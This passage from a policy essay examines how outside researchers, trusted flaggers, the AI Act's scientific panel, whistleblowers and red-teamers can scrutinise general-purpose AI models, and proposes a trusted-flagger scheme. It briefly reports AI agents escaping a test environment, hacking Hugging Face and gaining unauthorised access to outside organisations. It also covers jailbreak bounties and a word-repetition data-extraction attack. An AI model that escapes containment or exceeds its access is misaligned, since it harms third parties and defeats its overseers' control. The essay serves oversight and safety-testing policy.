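**Tests before release** are mostly unavailable to researchers too. A new model behind ChatGPT's search function might count as a feature whose risks OpenAI has to assess before launch. Researchers could then ask for the test results OpenAI used in that assessment. But a test of whether an unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon would be hard to link to the risks of a search engine, and falls under the AI Act instead.

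ChatGPT's designation does not cover other companies' products, even when they use the same model. If a bank builds a customer assistant on an OpenAI model, the assistant's users do not count towards ChatGPT's total, and researchers cannot use ChatGPT's designation to get the bank's records. The DSA may still apply to the model if the other product is itself a very large service. According to Stieffatre, the Commission indicated in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the DSA if they were part of a service it had already designated.

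### Grok on X

The Commission has already applied this approach to Grok, the chatbot built into X. On 26 January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems. PPC Land connects the investigation to fears about child safety. X was already a very large platform and had to assess the risks of its features, so the Commission did not have to decide first whether Grok was a search engine. A Commission source told Stieffatre that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

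Outsiders can also do more when an AI feature publishes its output on a platform. Suppose a user gets a chatbot on a social network to turn a classmate's photo into a sexual image, and the chatbot posts it in a public thread. A trusted flagger can report the post, vetted researchers can study how widely such images spread, and the auditor can check whether the company assessed the risk before launching the feature.

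If the user makes the same image in ChatGPT and doesn't share it, no flagger will see it. If the user posts it on Instagram, any flagger's notice goes to Meta, and OpenAI may never learn that its model produced the image.

Even on a social network, removing a post does not stop the chatbot from making another image. The DSA also applies to Grok because Grok is part of X, so it does not automatically cover other products that use the same model. PPC Land's enforcement timeline, which runs to the end of August, lists no findings in the Grok case, so it is unclear whether the Commission can make X change what Grok can produce or only how X handles the results.

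## What outsiders can do about general-purpose AI models today

The DSA applies to AI models only through very large services that use them, such as ChatGPT's search function and Grok on X. For everything else, outsiders depend on the AI Act and on what developers allow. In both cases, the Commission or the developer selects most of the outsiders who are given a role.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

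Article 68 of the AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and national authorities. Members must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI developers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. These conditions closely resemble those for trusted flaggers, but only individuals, not organisations, can join the panel. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed 60 experts for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). At least 80% of them must come from the EU or close partner countries such as Norway (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

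Most panel members are academics. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, as chair and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as a member. A few have worked at organisations that test models for developers. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, and both organisations have tested OpenAI models before release. This experience is useful because few other people have examined unreleased models, but such organisations depend on developers for access. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest so others can check for conflicts.

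The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the AI Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground could cover a model that its developer has failed to declare. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons.

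An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members (31 votes on a panel of 60), according to the copy of the panel's rules published by Springlex (2025). The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, but Article 90 does not oblige it to do either. A platform, by contrast, must at least decide on a trusted flagger's notice and explain its decision.

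On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. No alert appears to have become public by early December. Article 90 does not require the Commission to publish alerts, so it may have received one without announcing it.

Other outsiders have no formal way to put evidence before the panel. A university laboratory that found a model giving detailed help with a biological weapon could write to a panel member, because the panel may use information it gathers on its own initiative. The member would then have to persuade at least 30 colleagues to support a warning. This procedure is demanding for a single flaw, but reasonable for a warning that could lead the Commission to restrict a model.

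Civil society has seats on a separate Advisory Forum, whose 174 members also come from universities and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The forum can advise the Commission on how to apply the law, but it cannot issue qualified alerts.

### Evaluations on the Commission's behalf

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office may carry out these evaluations if the developer's documents do not show whether it has complied with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

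These experts could see far more than a vetted researcher could realistically expect under the DSA. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to source code, model weights and the computers that run the model. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer does not learn which tests the experts ran and then prepare the model for them.

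The Commission chooses the experts through an open call or a public tender, or appoints panel members directly. It must consider whether a candidate shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, or has had a contract with one in the past 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically exclude a candidate. This flexibility is probably necessary, because the people who know a model best are often those who recently tested it for its developer. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether the objection is justified.

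Under Article 92, the Commission can draw on experts to evaluate a model, but no one else can demand an evaluation. The experts must keep confidential information secret, and the regulation gives them no right to publish their findings, so the public may never learn what they found. No such evaluation appears to have become public by early December.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain about a suspected infringement, and authorities must take the complaint into account, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. The AI Office has an online form for complaints about the AI systems it supervises. These include products, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model.

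The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out model developers' duties. A consumer group can use the form to complain that a chatbot pretends to be human, but not that the developer failed to test whether the model helps with cyberattacks, the kind of harm the AI Act's systemic risk rules are meant to address.

Only "downstream providers" (companies and others that build AI systems on someone else's model) have a right to complain about breaches of the model rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to explain why they qualify and to supply enough information for the Commission to assess the complaint. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing the proceedings without a decision.

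A downstream provider knows the model from daily use and may notice, for instance, that an update has weakened its safeguards. But its product depends on the model's developer, whom it may not want to annoy. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes those who offer a system free of charge, so a charity that runs a public advice chatbot on a commercial model would probably qualify. Civil society groups could use this route to report dangerous models, but it makes little sense to require them to launch a chatbot first.

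California's law on advanced AI, SB 53 of 2025, is broader in this respect. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident involving an advanced model. But the reporting system covers only serious incidents, and a developer's failure to test a model properly would not usually count as one.

In the EU, people with a professional connection to a model developer have a better way to report violations than the public does. Through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can anonymously report a violation and answer the AI Office's follow-up questions. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and normally reports back on what it has done within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

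Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected these people from retaliation, such as dismissal. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, so it probably protects staff at a testing firm that a developer has hired. It also generally overrides confidentiality agreements when a person reasonably believes a report is necessary to reveal a breach. A paid evaluator could therefore tell the AI Office about test results that the developer had concealed. A student who found the same problem with an ordinary account could not use the tool, because they have no professional connection to the developer.

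### What the Code of Practice promises testers

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them but does not explicitly require them to involve outsiders. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) fills part of this gap. Independent experts drafted it, and developers can sign it to show how they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

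Developers that sign this chapter must have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release. The developer chooses them, but they need experience of the risk in question and of testing models. It must also give them:

- the access they need, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with few or no safeguards;
- information about the model, such as relevant training data and earlier test results;
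- enough time, with at least 20 business days suggested for most tests;
- enough computing power and technical support.

The version without safeguards is particularly important. If a model refuses every question about viruses, testers cannot tell whether it would be able to answer a criminal who got around the refusals.

A developer can skip external testing in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The second is when it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. In both cases it must justify its decision to the AI Office. A developer could qualify for the second exception by offering evaluators unattractive terms, so the AI Office should ask what terms it offered.

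The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the developer's own report on the model. According to the Code, evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, but only as far as their confidentiality agreements allow, so a restrictive agreement can leave them with little they can publish.

The Code requires that, after release, developers give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers must publish the criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission, since a model trained on the tests can do well on them without being safer.

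The Code also protects these evaluators from "legal or technical retaliation", such as a lawsuit or an account ban. They must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's procedure for reporting flaws, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The delay may be longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would make an attack much easier.

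These are generous terms for people the developer has accepted, but the Code does not require developers to offer an appeal to those they reject. It is also unclear how an evaluator could enforce the promises. The AI Office can check whether signatories follow the Code. But if a developer wrongly closes an evaluator's account, the evaluator cannot use the public complaint form, because the promise relates to the model duties in Article 55, which the form does not cover. The evaluator would have to write to the AI Office informally.

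The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses the Code's rules on external evaluators as a benchmark for eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies. The comparison is reasonable, but a developer that has not signed the Code can try to comply with the AI Act in another way. If it relied on internal testing alone, the Commission would have to show that this was inadequate.

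### First enforcement and the research exemption

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and access to models, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

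*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models. The office asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed that it asked about external evaluation. Neither the questions nor the answers appear to be public.

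The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed two incidents over the summer, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, which considered them insufficient.

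In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could start that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a strong defence. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Its definition of general-purpose AI models also excludes models used only for research or development at that stage. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He added that the Act's drafters had not foreseen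 agents that escape during tests.

A Commission official gave Euronews the opposite view, saying that the Commission would not police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison shows why the public would want such a rule, but it is weaker evidence that the rule exists. The Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, which is normally a deliberate commercial decision, whereas an escape is an accident. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and hacking Hugging Face was presumably not an intended purpose.

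The Commission has a better argument for models that the companies already sell or later released. A developer must assess the risks of such a model, and an escape during testing is relevant evidence. If the company ignored that evidence in its risk assessment, the Commission could penalise the faulty assessment without claiming authority over the test. Bloomberg's sources seem to have meant something similar when they said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

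A broad exemption would leave a large gap for outsiders. Developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else can try them, and the Code's external testing comes only as a model approaches release. According to Euronews, members of the scientific panel told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported. An employee who reported one might also face the argument that no law had been broken. The Whistleblower Directive protects people who reasonably believed their report fell within its scope, which should help until the courts settle the question.

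### Testing before release

Some developers let outsiders test unreleased models before any law required it. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do much of this testing. Developers choose which models to submit and when, under voluntary agreements. Taxpayers pay for the two bodies' staff.

Outside testers can get very good access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both bodies early versions of its safeguards, along with models whose protection ranged from none to full. The testers found ways to disguise harmful requests so that Anthropic's filters missed them, and one of these led the company to restructure its safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI found flaws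 that would let an attacker take control of a user's ChatGPT Agent session, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

These accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in showing that they respond well to criticism. The institutes publish some of their own results but leave out details that would help attackers. The public cannot tell how many serious findings remain confidential or whether a developer released a model against an institute's advice.

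Non-profit evaluators are less independent of developers because they lack government backing. METR, a Californian organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI gave METR four weeks of access to the model, including its written reasoning, and answered a list of questions about its training. METR accepts free use of models but no payment for its evaluations.

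Even so, OpenAI kept some control over the result. To its credit, METR disclosed in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report because METR had received sensitive information. A legal review for trade secrets is understandable, but requiring approval from communications staff is harder to justify, since their job is to protect the company's reputation.

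Other evaluators do take money. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it offers to pay outside assessors, some of whom decline, and that payment never depends on the results. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an assessor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to soften its criticism, as DSA auditors do.

Developers also decide how much access evaluators get, and limited access makes tests less reliable. An evaluator that can only send questions to a finished product may miss abilities that safeguards hide. One that gets access only a few days before launch may not have time to write tests for what the new model does differently. The Code's minimum terms are meant to address both problems. The AI Office could compare those terms with the access evaluators actually received.

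### Researcher programmes and bug bounties

Most academics who study AI models never get such privileged access. They use the public version or apply for free credits, which pay for sending questions to a model through its API. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits and reviewed applications every three months. Anthropic has run a similar programme for research on AI safety and reviewed applications monthly.

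In both cases the company selects the researchers and pays the cost, and the researchers normally decide what to publish. But they usually get the same models as paying customers. With $1,000, a researcher can ask a model many thousands of short questions, but can't get a version without safeguards, the records of how other people use the product, or the developer's internal test results.

Bug bounties pay people for finding specific flaws. They began in software security, where a company might reward someone who finds a way to read other customers' files. Some AI developers have extended them to "jailbreaks", which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $25,000 for finding a universal jailbreak in a new version of its safeguards, meaning one that would work on many dangerous questions. OpenAI offered the same amount that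 year for a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks.

Here too, the developer chooses the participants and the subject. It also controls publication. OpenAI required participants in its GPT-5 bounty to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, findings and communications. It makes sense to keep a working method of getting weapons advice secret, but the agreement could also prevent a tester from revealing that the company took months to fix the flaw or decided not to fix it.

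Bounties also reward only the kinds of flaws a company wants reported. Someone who discovers that a chatbot encourages delusions in lonely users, or gives worse medical advice in Romanian than in English, may find no programme that covers the problem.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Developers' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards. An uninvited tester who tries to show that a model will write malware has to break these terms, and the company can then close the tester's account and, in principle, sue.

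Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that this discourages useful research. ("Red teaming" means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.) Many of them do such research themselves, so they would benefit from the change they propose. They want developers to make two promises:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The developer would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow established rules for reporting flaws.
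- **A technical safe harbour.** The developer would not close or restrict the accounts of good-faith testers.

The legal promise is easier to give because the company can look at a researcher's conduct before deciding whether to sue, so it does not have to recognise researchers in advance. The promise would not protect someone who sold a jailbreak to criminals.

The technical promise is harder, because software that detects dangerous requests cannot tell a biologist testing a model from a terrorist using one. If a company exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, its safeguards would be useless. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, so that the company would not choose its own critics. Companies could instead suspend suspicious accounts but offer a transparent appeal. This would be much easier to introduce, but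 less useful during a time-sensitive study.

Some developers had safe harbours for conventional security research in 2024. Longpre and colleagues found these too narrow because they often didn't cover problems with a model's behaviour. Some companies also reserved the sole right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, which gave little reassurance to researchers planning to publish results that could embarrass the company.

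*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) covers what should happen after a tester finds a flaw. It recommends standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaws, and a central body that passes reports to every developer affected. A standard report would identify the model and version, describe how to reproduce the problem, and estimate how serious it is.

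The central body is the most original part of the proposal. Models from different companies often share weaknesses because developers use similar data and training methods. A jailbreak that someone finds in one chatbot may also work in five others, and today the finder has to locate six reporting channels and explain the problem six times. Most people will contact one company or post the jailbreak online.

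An earlier case shows how careful disclosure can work. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes revealed parts of its training data, including people's contact details, if a user asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. But some of them worked at Google DeepMind, and an unknown student might have found it harder to get a reply.

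Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. They pay bounties for jailbreaks, treating flaws in a model's behaviour like security bugs, though only for a few kinds of harm. The Code bans both legal and technical retaliation, which covers both halves of the safe harbour, and its limit of 30 business days is shorter than the 90 days that Nasr and colleagues waited. The Code also requires signatories to tell outsiders how to report serious incidents to the company or the authorities.

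But the Code protects evaluators that the developer has accepted, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect anyone who tests in good faith. No large developer is known to have let an independent body decide which researchers' accounts to protect, so an uninvited tester still depends on the company's goodwill.

### The Cathedral dispute

A dispute in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to agree on what counts as good faith. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights or conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking its bug bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research, according to eSecurity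 Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

Both sides have a commercial interest in their version. Cathedral gains publicity from a dramatic breach, and Anthropic has customers to reassure. No independent body appears to have examined whether the researchers stayed within the rules, so outsiders have no good basis for deciding who is right.

The case concerned a company's computer systems, whereas most proposals for AI safe harbours concern the behaviour of models. Someone who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions mainly affects their own account, but someone who enters a company's network may see information about people who never agreed to take part. A promise to protect people who test a model's behaviour should therefore not automatically cover people who enter a company's network.

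AI agents make it harder for researchers to test only the systems they have permission to test. A researcher might ask an agent to look for weaknesses in a permitted system, and the agent might follow a link into one that is off limits. The researcher would then need to show that they had set sensible limits and stopped the agent in time. A safe harbour should therefore specify which systems are open to testing and what testers must do if they find personal data.

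A developer can promise not to sue testers itself, but it cannot give them permission to test someone else's product, such as the software through which Cathedral entered. Criminal hacking laws may also apply regardless of what the companies agree. Only lawmakers could protect testers from third-party claims and prosecution, and they would have good reason to set stricter conditions than a single developer would.

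### Existing rights and gaps

| Route | Who can use it | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | The AI Office can investigate the model | The Commission need not act, and other outsiders have no formal way to submit evidence |
| Commission evaluation | Experts the Commission appoints | Access up to the level of the developer's employees | Outsiders cannot demand one, and the experts have no right to publish |
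| Complaint about an AI system | Anyone | Authorities must take it into account | The AI Office's form excludes the duties of model developers |
| Complaint about a model | Downstream providers | The Commission must hear the complainant before it closes proceedings without a decision | Most researchers and civil society groups do not qualify |
| Whistleblower report | People with a professional connection to the developer | Anonymity, feedback and protection from retaliation | The research exemption may cover problems in internal testing |
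| Evaluation before release under the Code | Evaluators the developer chooses | Deep access, and usually at least 20 business days | Confidentiality agreements can restrict publication |
| Evaluation after release under the Code | Applicants the developer accepts | Free access, no retaliation and a limit on publication delays | Rejected applicants have no guaranteed appeal, and evaluators have no clear way to enforce the promises |
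| Testing by a government institute | Institutes with a voluntary agreement | Early access, sometimes without safeguards | The developer decides which models to submit |
| Researcher programme | Researchers the company approves | Free credits and usually freedom to publish | Usually only the models that customers can already use |
| Bug bounty | Often only invited testers | Payment for particular flaws | The company sets the scope and may require secrecy |
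| Testing without an invitation | Anyone with an account | Freedom to choose the subject | The company may close the account or sue |

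## A trusted flagger scheme for AI models

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot, but the AI Act does not oblige developers to answer outsiders who report faults in the underlying model. Under a trusted flagger scheme, a public authority would approve organisations with expertise in particular harms, and developers would have to prioritise these organisations' reports and reply by a deadline.

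The main argument for such a scheme is that specialists notice faults that developers miss. A poisons helpline knows which first-aid mistakes parents make and how they describe an accident when panicking. Few AI companies are likely to employ anyone with that knowledge. Testing before release also misses some faults. In May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected in the Commons that the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release analysis of models had not prevented what Grok went on to produce (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026).

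### How a faulty model differs from an illegal post

| | Notice about a post | Report about a model |
|---|---|---|
| What the flagger has found | One item at one address | A tendency to give harmful answers to certain prompts |
| Evidence | The item and the law it breaks | Repeated trials, because answers vary |
| Legal status | Illegal, in the flagger's view | Often lawful |
| Remedy | Remove or block the item | Retrain the model, add a filter or change its instructions |
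| Who bears the cost of a mistake | Mainly the person who posted the item and their audience | Everyone who asks similar questions |
| Checking the remedy | Open the address again | Repeat the test with new prompts |

Much of Article 22 could still apply. An authority could vet AI flaggers for expertise and independence, require yearly reports and withdraw the status from careless ones. Their accuracy would probably be easier to judge than that of content flaggers, because a developer can repeat a test, whereas lawyers may disagree on whether a post is hate speech.

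Developers would have less incentive to act on reports than platforms do. A platform that ignores a clear notice can become liable for the post, but ignoring a report about a model's lawful answers creates no such liability under the DSA. Lawmakers would need to add another incentive, such as fines for developers that repeatedly ignore reports.

### A sample report

Suppose a charity that runs a poisons helpline in Romania writes 40 questions from parents whose child has swallowed drain cleaner or a similar product. It puts each question to a model ten times, starting a new conversation each time. In 12 of the 400 trials, the model tells the parent to make the child vomit, which can burn the throat a second time. The charity's report might look like this:

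| Part of the report | What the charity writes |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, the test dates and the settings, with access through the developer's API |
| Prompts | All 40 questions in Romanian, with English translations |
| What counts as a failure | Any answer that recommends vomiting after a child swallows a corrosive product |
| Failure rate | 12 of 400 trials (3%), with results for each question |
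| Severity | High, because a parent could follow the advice within minutes and injure the child |
| Affected products | The developer's own chatbot and a pharmacy chain's assistant, where the charity saw the same answer |

The 3% is only an estimate. The Wilson interval is a common way to calculate how uncertain it is. In the formula, p is the observed failure rate (0.03), n is the number of trials (400), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

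[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The resulting range is 1.7% to 5.2%. If parents ask the model 10,000 such questions a month, and their questions resemble the charity's, the model might give between 170 and 520 dangerous answers. Outsiders can't easily check whether the questions are similar, because the developer holds the records of what people ask.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the model failed six times out of ten on two questions and never on the other 38, the charity has found two questions that the model handles very badly, and the overall interval is misleading. The report therefore needs results for each question.

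The charity sends the report to the developer and the AI Office. The developer might reasonably get five business days to say whether it can reproduce the fault, and 30 business days to decide what to do about it. The 30-day limit matches the Code of Practice's usual limit on publication delays. The developer could quickly add a filter that answers poisoning questions with an emergency number, and retrain the model later. It could also reject the report, for example because it had already withdrawn that version of the model, but it would have to give reasons.

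After the fix, the charity tests the model again with 40 new questions, in case the developer corrected only the answers to the first set. No failures in the 400 new trials would be clear evidence of improvement, although the interval would still extend to almost 1%. Six failures would halve the observed rate, but a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

The charity would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 0.1%. A toxicologist who spent a minute on each answer would need 50 hours to read them all. The authority should therefore ask for large tests only when a rare failure would be very serious. The charity should also ask some harmless questions, such as how to store bleach, to check that the model has not started refusing all questions about cleaning products.

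### Lawful but harmful answers

Bad first-aid advice is dangerous but usually lawful, so a scheme limited to illegal content, like the one in Article 22, would miss it. But a scheme that also covered lawful answers would give organisations approved by a public authority a way to influence what a model tells all its users.

This objection is stronger for models than for platforms. The author of a removed post usually finds out and can appeal, but nobody receives a statement of reasons when a developer retrains a model to avoid a subject. If a flagger reported a model's criticism of a government's migration policy as disinformation, the developer might find it easier to make the model avoid the subject than to contest the report.

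The law should list the faults for which flaggers' reports get priority. The list could include illegal output, as well as lawful output that endangers life, health or security, if experts can test it against an agreed standard. For example, toxicologists agree that someone who has swallowed drain cleaner should not be made to vomit, but no such standard exists for opinions on migration. Government bodies should not be flaggers for models, because developers could feel pressured by them, as platforms do. Developers should publish a short description of each change they make in response to a report, so that others can test whether the change went too far.

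Some risk would remain because people also disagree politically about parts of medicine, such as abortion. A short list would leave out some real harms, but it is a better starting point than a general power to report "harmful" answers.

### Who should receive a report

The developer should receive every report, because it can correct the model for all the products that use it. The maker of an affected product should also get a copy. The pharmacy chain, for example, may be able to add a warning to its assistant the same day, and its own instructions to the model may have caused or worsened the fault. Flaggers often won't know which model a product uses, so product makers should have to forward reports to the developer.

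The AI Office should also receive a copy of each report, but it should not have to rule on every one. It could check whether developers meet their deadlines and notice when several models have the same fault. It could also pass serious reports to the scientific panel, which would give outsiders a formal way to reach the panel.

Developers could agree to all this in a new version of the Code, which would be faster than changing the law. But the Code binds only its signatories, and dangerous first-aid advice in Romanian might not qualify as a systemic risk. A scheme covering serious faults that fall short of systemic risk would probably need legislation.

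The scheme could also duplicate security disclosure. If a tester finds that a chatbot reveals other customers' conversations, the company's security team needs to know at once, and sending a second report elsewhere adds work and another chance of a leak. Such flaws should go through the existing security channel. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because they are both security flaws and faults in a model's behaviour. The developer should accept jailbreak reports through either channel, give each jailbreak one case number and count the deadline from the first submission. The standard flaw reports that Longpre and colleagues proposed would make this easier.

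### What priority would mean

On a platform, priority mostly determines how soon a moderator looks at a notice. For a model, reproducing a fault may take an hour and correcting it may take months, so the law should treat these steps separately. Developers should first try to reproduce the faults that trusted flaggers report, then repair the most severe faults first, whoever reported them.

AI agents could overwhelm this queue, because one person can use them to write thousands of prompts and reports overnight. Developers can also use agents to check reports. If the charity supplies its prompts and a clear definition of failure, software can rerun the 400 trials, and staff need to read only the doubtful answers. Automated checking works less well for faults that only a specialist can recognise.

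Three rules would limit the load. Flaggers should send one report for each fault, even if they have a thousand examples of it. A person with relevant expertise should check the failures before the flagger reports them. Each flagger should have only a limited number of priority reports open at once, perhaps ten, except in emergencies.

A flagger should lose its priority if its reports often cannot be reproduced. But a developer has an interest in claiming that it cannot reproduce an embarrassing fault, so the AI Office should rerun a sample of disputed tests itself.

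### Dangerous details and illegal evidence

The charity could publish its questions without helping anyone to hurt a child, but a biologist who published a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a toxin could help someone make it. Reports like the biologist's should have two parts. A short summary would give the model, the type of fault, its severity and the failure rate. An annex would contain the prompts and answers, and only named staff at the developer and the AI Office could open it. The summary could become public after the deadline, but the annex would stay secret for as long as the method worked on any widely used model.

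Secrecy is not enough for child abuse imagery, because the evidence itself is illegal. In the UK, making or possessing such images is a crime, even to test a model. Most companies have therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

### Authorised testers in the UK

Section 111 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this problem. It lets the government make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution for certain offences. A tester could check whether someone has built or adapted a tool to produce illegal images, or whether an ordinary model can produce them. An earlier draft covered only generators of child abuse images, but section 111 also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent.

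The UK government can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it and charge fees to recover its costs. It can also make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Parliament has to approve the regulations but does not vote on individual testers. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025) explains that the list of testers may change and that delays could leave gaps in testing.

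The power to make these regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but a charity has no defence under section 111 until regulations are in force and the government has authorised the charity. AISI is to help the Home Office consult on the conditions, which should prevent leaks and protect the wellbeing of the people who look at the images.

The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child abuse images online, as possible testers. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), the IWF welcomes the plan and offers to help. It reports that it identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Better detection could explain some of such a large increase, but probably not all of it. The IWF also found more AI-generated abuse images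 in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025 (IWF, 2026).

The foundation also points out that permitting tests is "not the same as requiring them", and it wants testing to be compulsory before release. Section 111 does not require developers to give testers access, answer their reports or fix anything, and it does not stop a company from closing a tester's account. It does offer testers protection from prosecution, which no developer's safe harbour can. An EU scheme for this kind of testing would need to protect testers legally and require developers to respond.

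The UK government wanted a single authorisation system for the whole country. *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a Scottish Parliament committee report, records the government's argument that separate powers could lead to different criteria and create legal uncertainty for testers. The committee replied that the two parliaments could have coordinated their rules instead. The EU would face a harder version of this problem because each member state has its own criminal law. Without new legislation, the AI Office could not protect testers it approved from prosecution in the 27 member states.

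### Who gets the status

AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations". That limit makes sense for abuse imagery, where every additional tester increases the risk of a leak, but it would be a poor rule for first-aid advice, where more testers would cover more languages and kinds of accident.

Any approval system also favours organisations that can handle paperwork. Sekwenz and colleagues report that applicants for trusted flagger status under the DSA have to supply financial and organisational data and prove their language and legal capacity. A student who finds a single serious fault will not go through that process.

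An approved flagger could instead adopt the student's finding by repeating the test, sending the report under its own name and crediting the student. This would open the priority queue to outsiders without filling it with unchecked claims. Flaggers would need money for the extra work, perhaps from a levy on developers, and they might still ignore findings outside their interests. The AI Office should therefore accept a few well-documented reports directly from outsiders.

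Applying for trusted flagger status could be simpler than under the DSA. Developers and the AI Office can rerun tests, so an applicant could submit three or four past reports for them to reproduce instead of describing its methods at length. The AI Office should award the status for general-purpose models, because it already supervises them and there are few large developers. Having a single authority would also avoid the differences between national coordinators that have held back flaggers in some countries. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, so it should publish its reasons for approving or refusing applicants, and a court should be able to review them.

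### Models that nobody can recall

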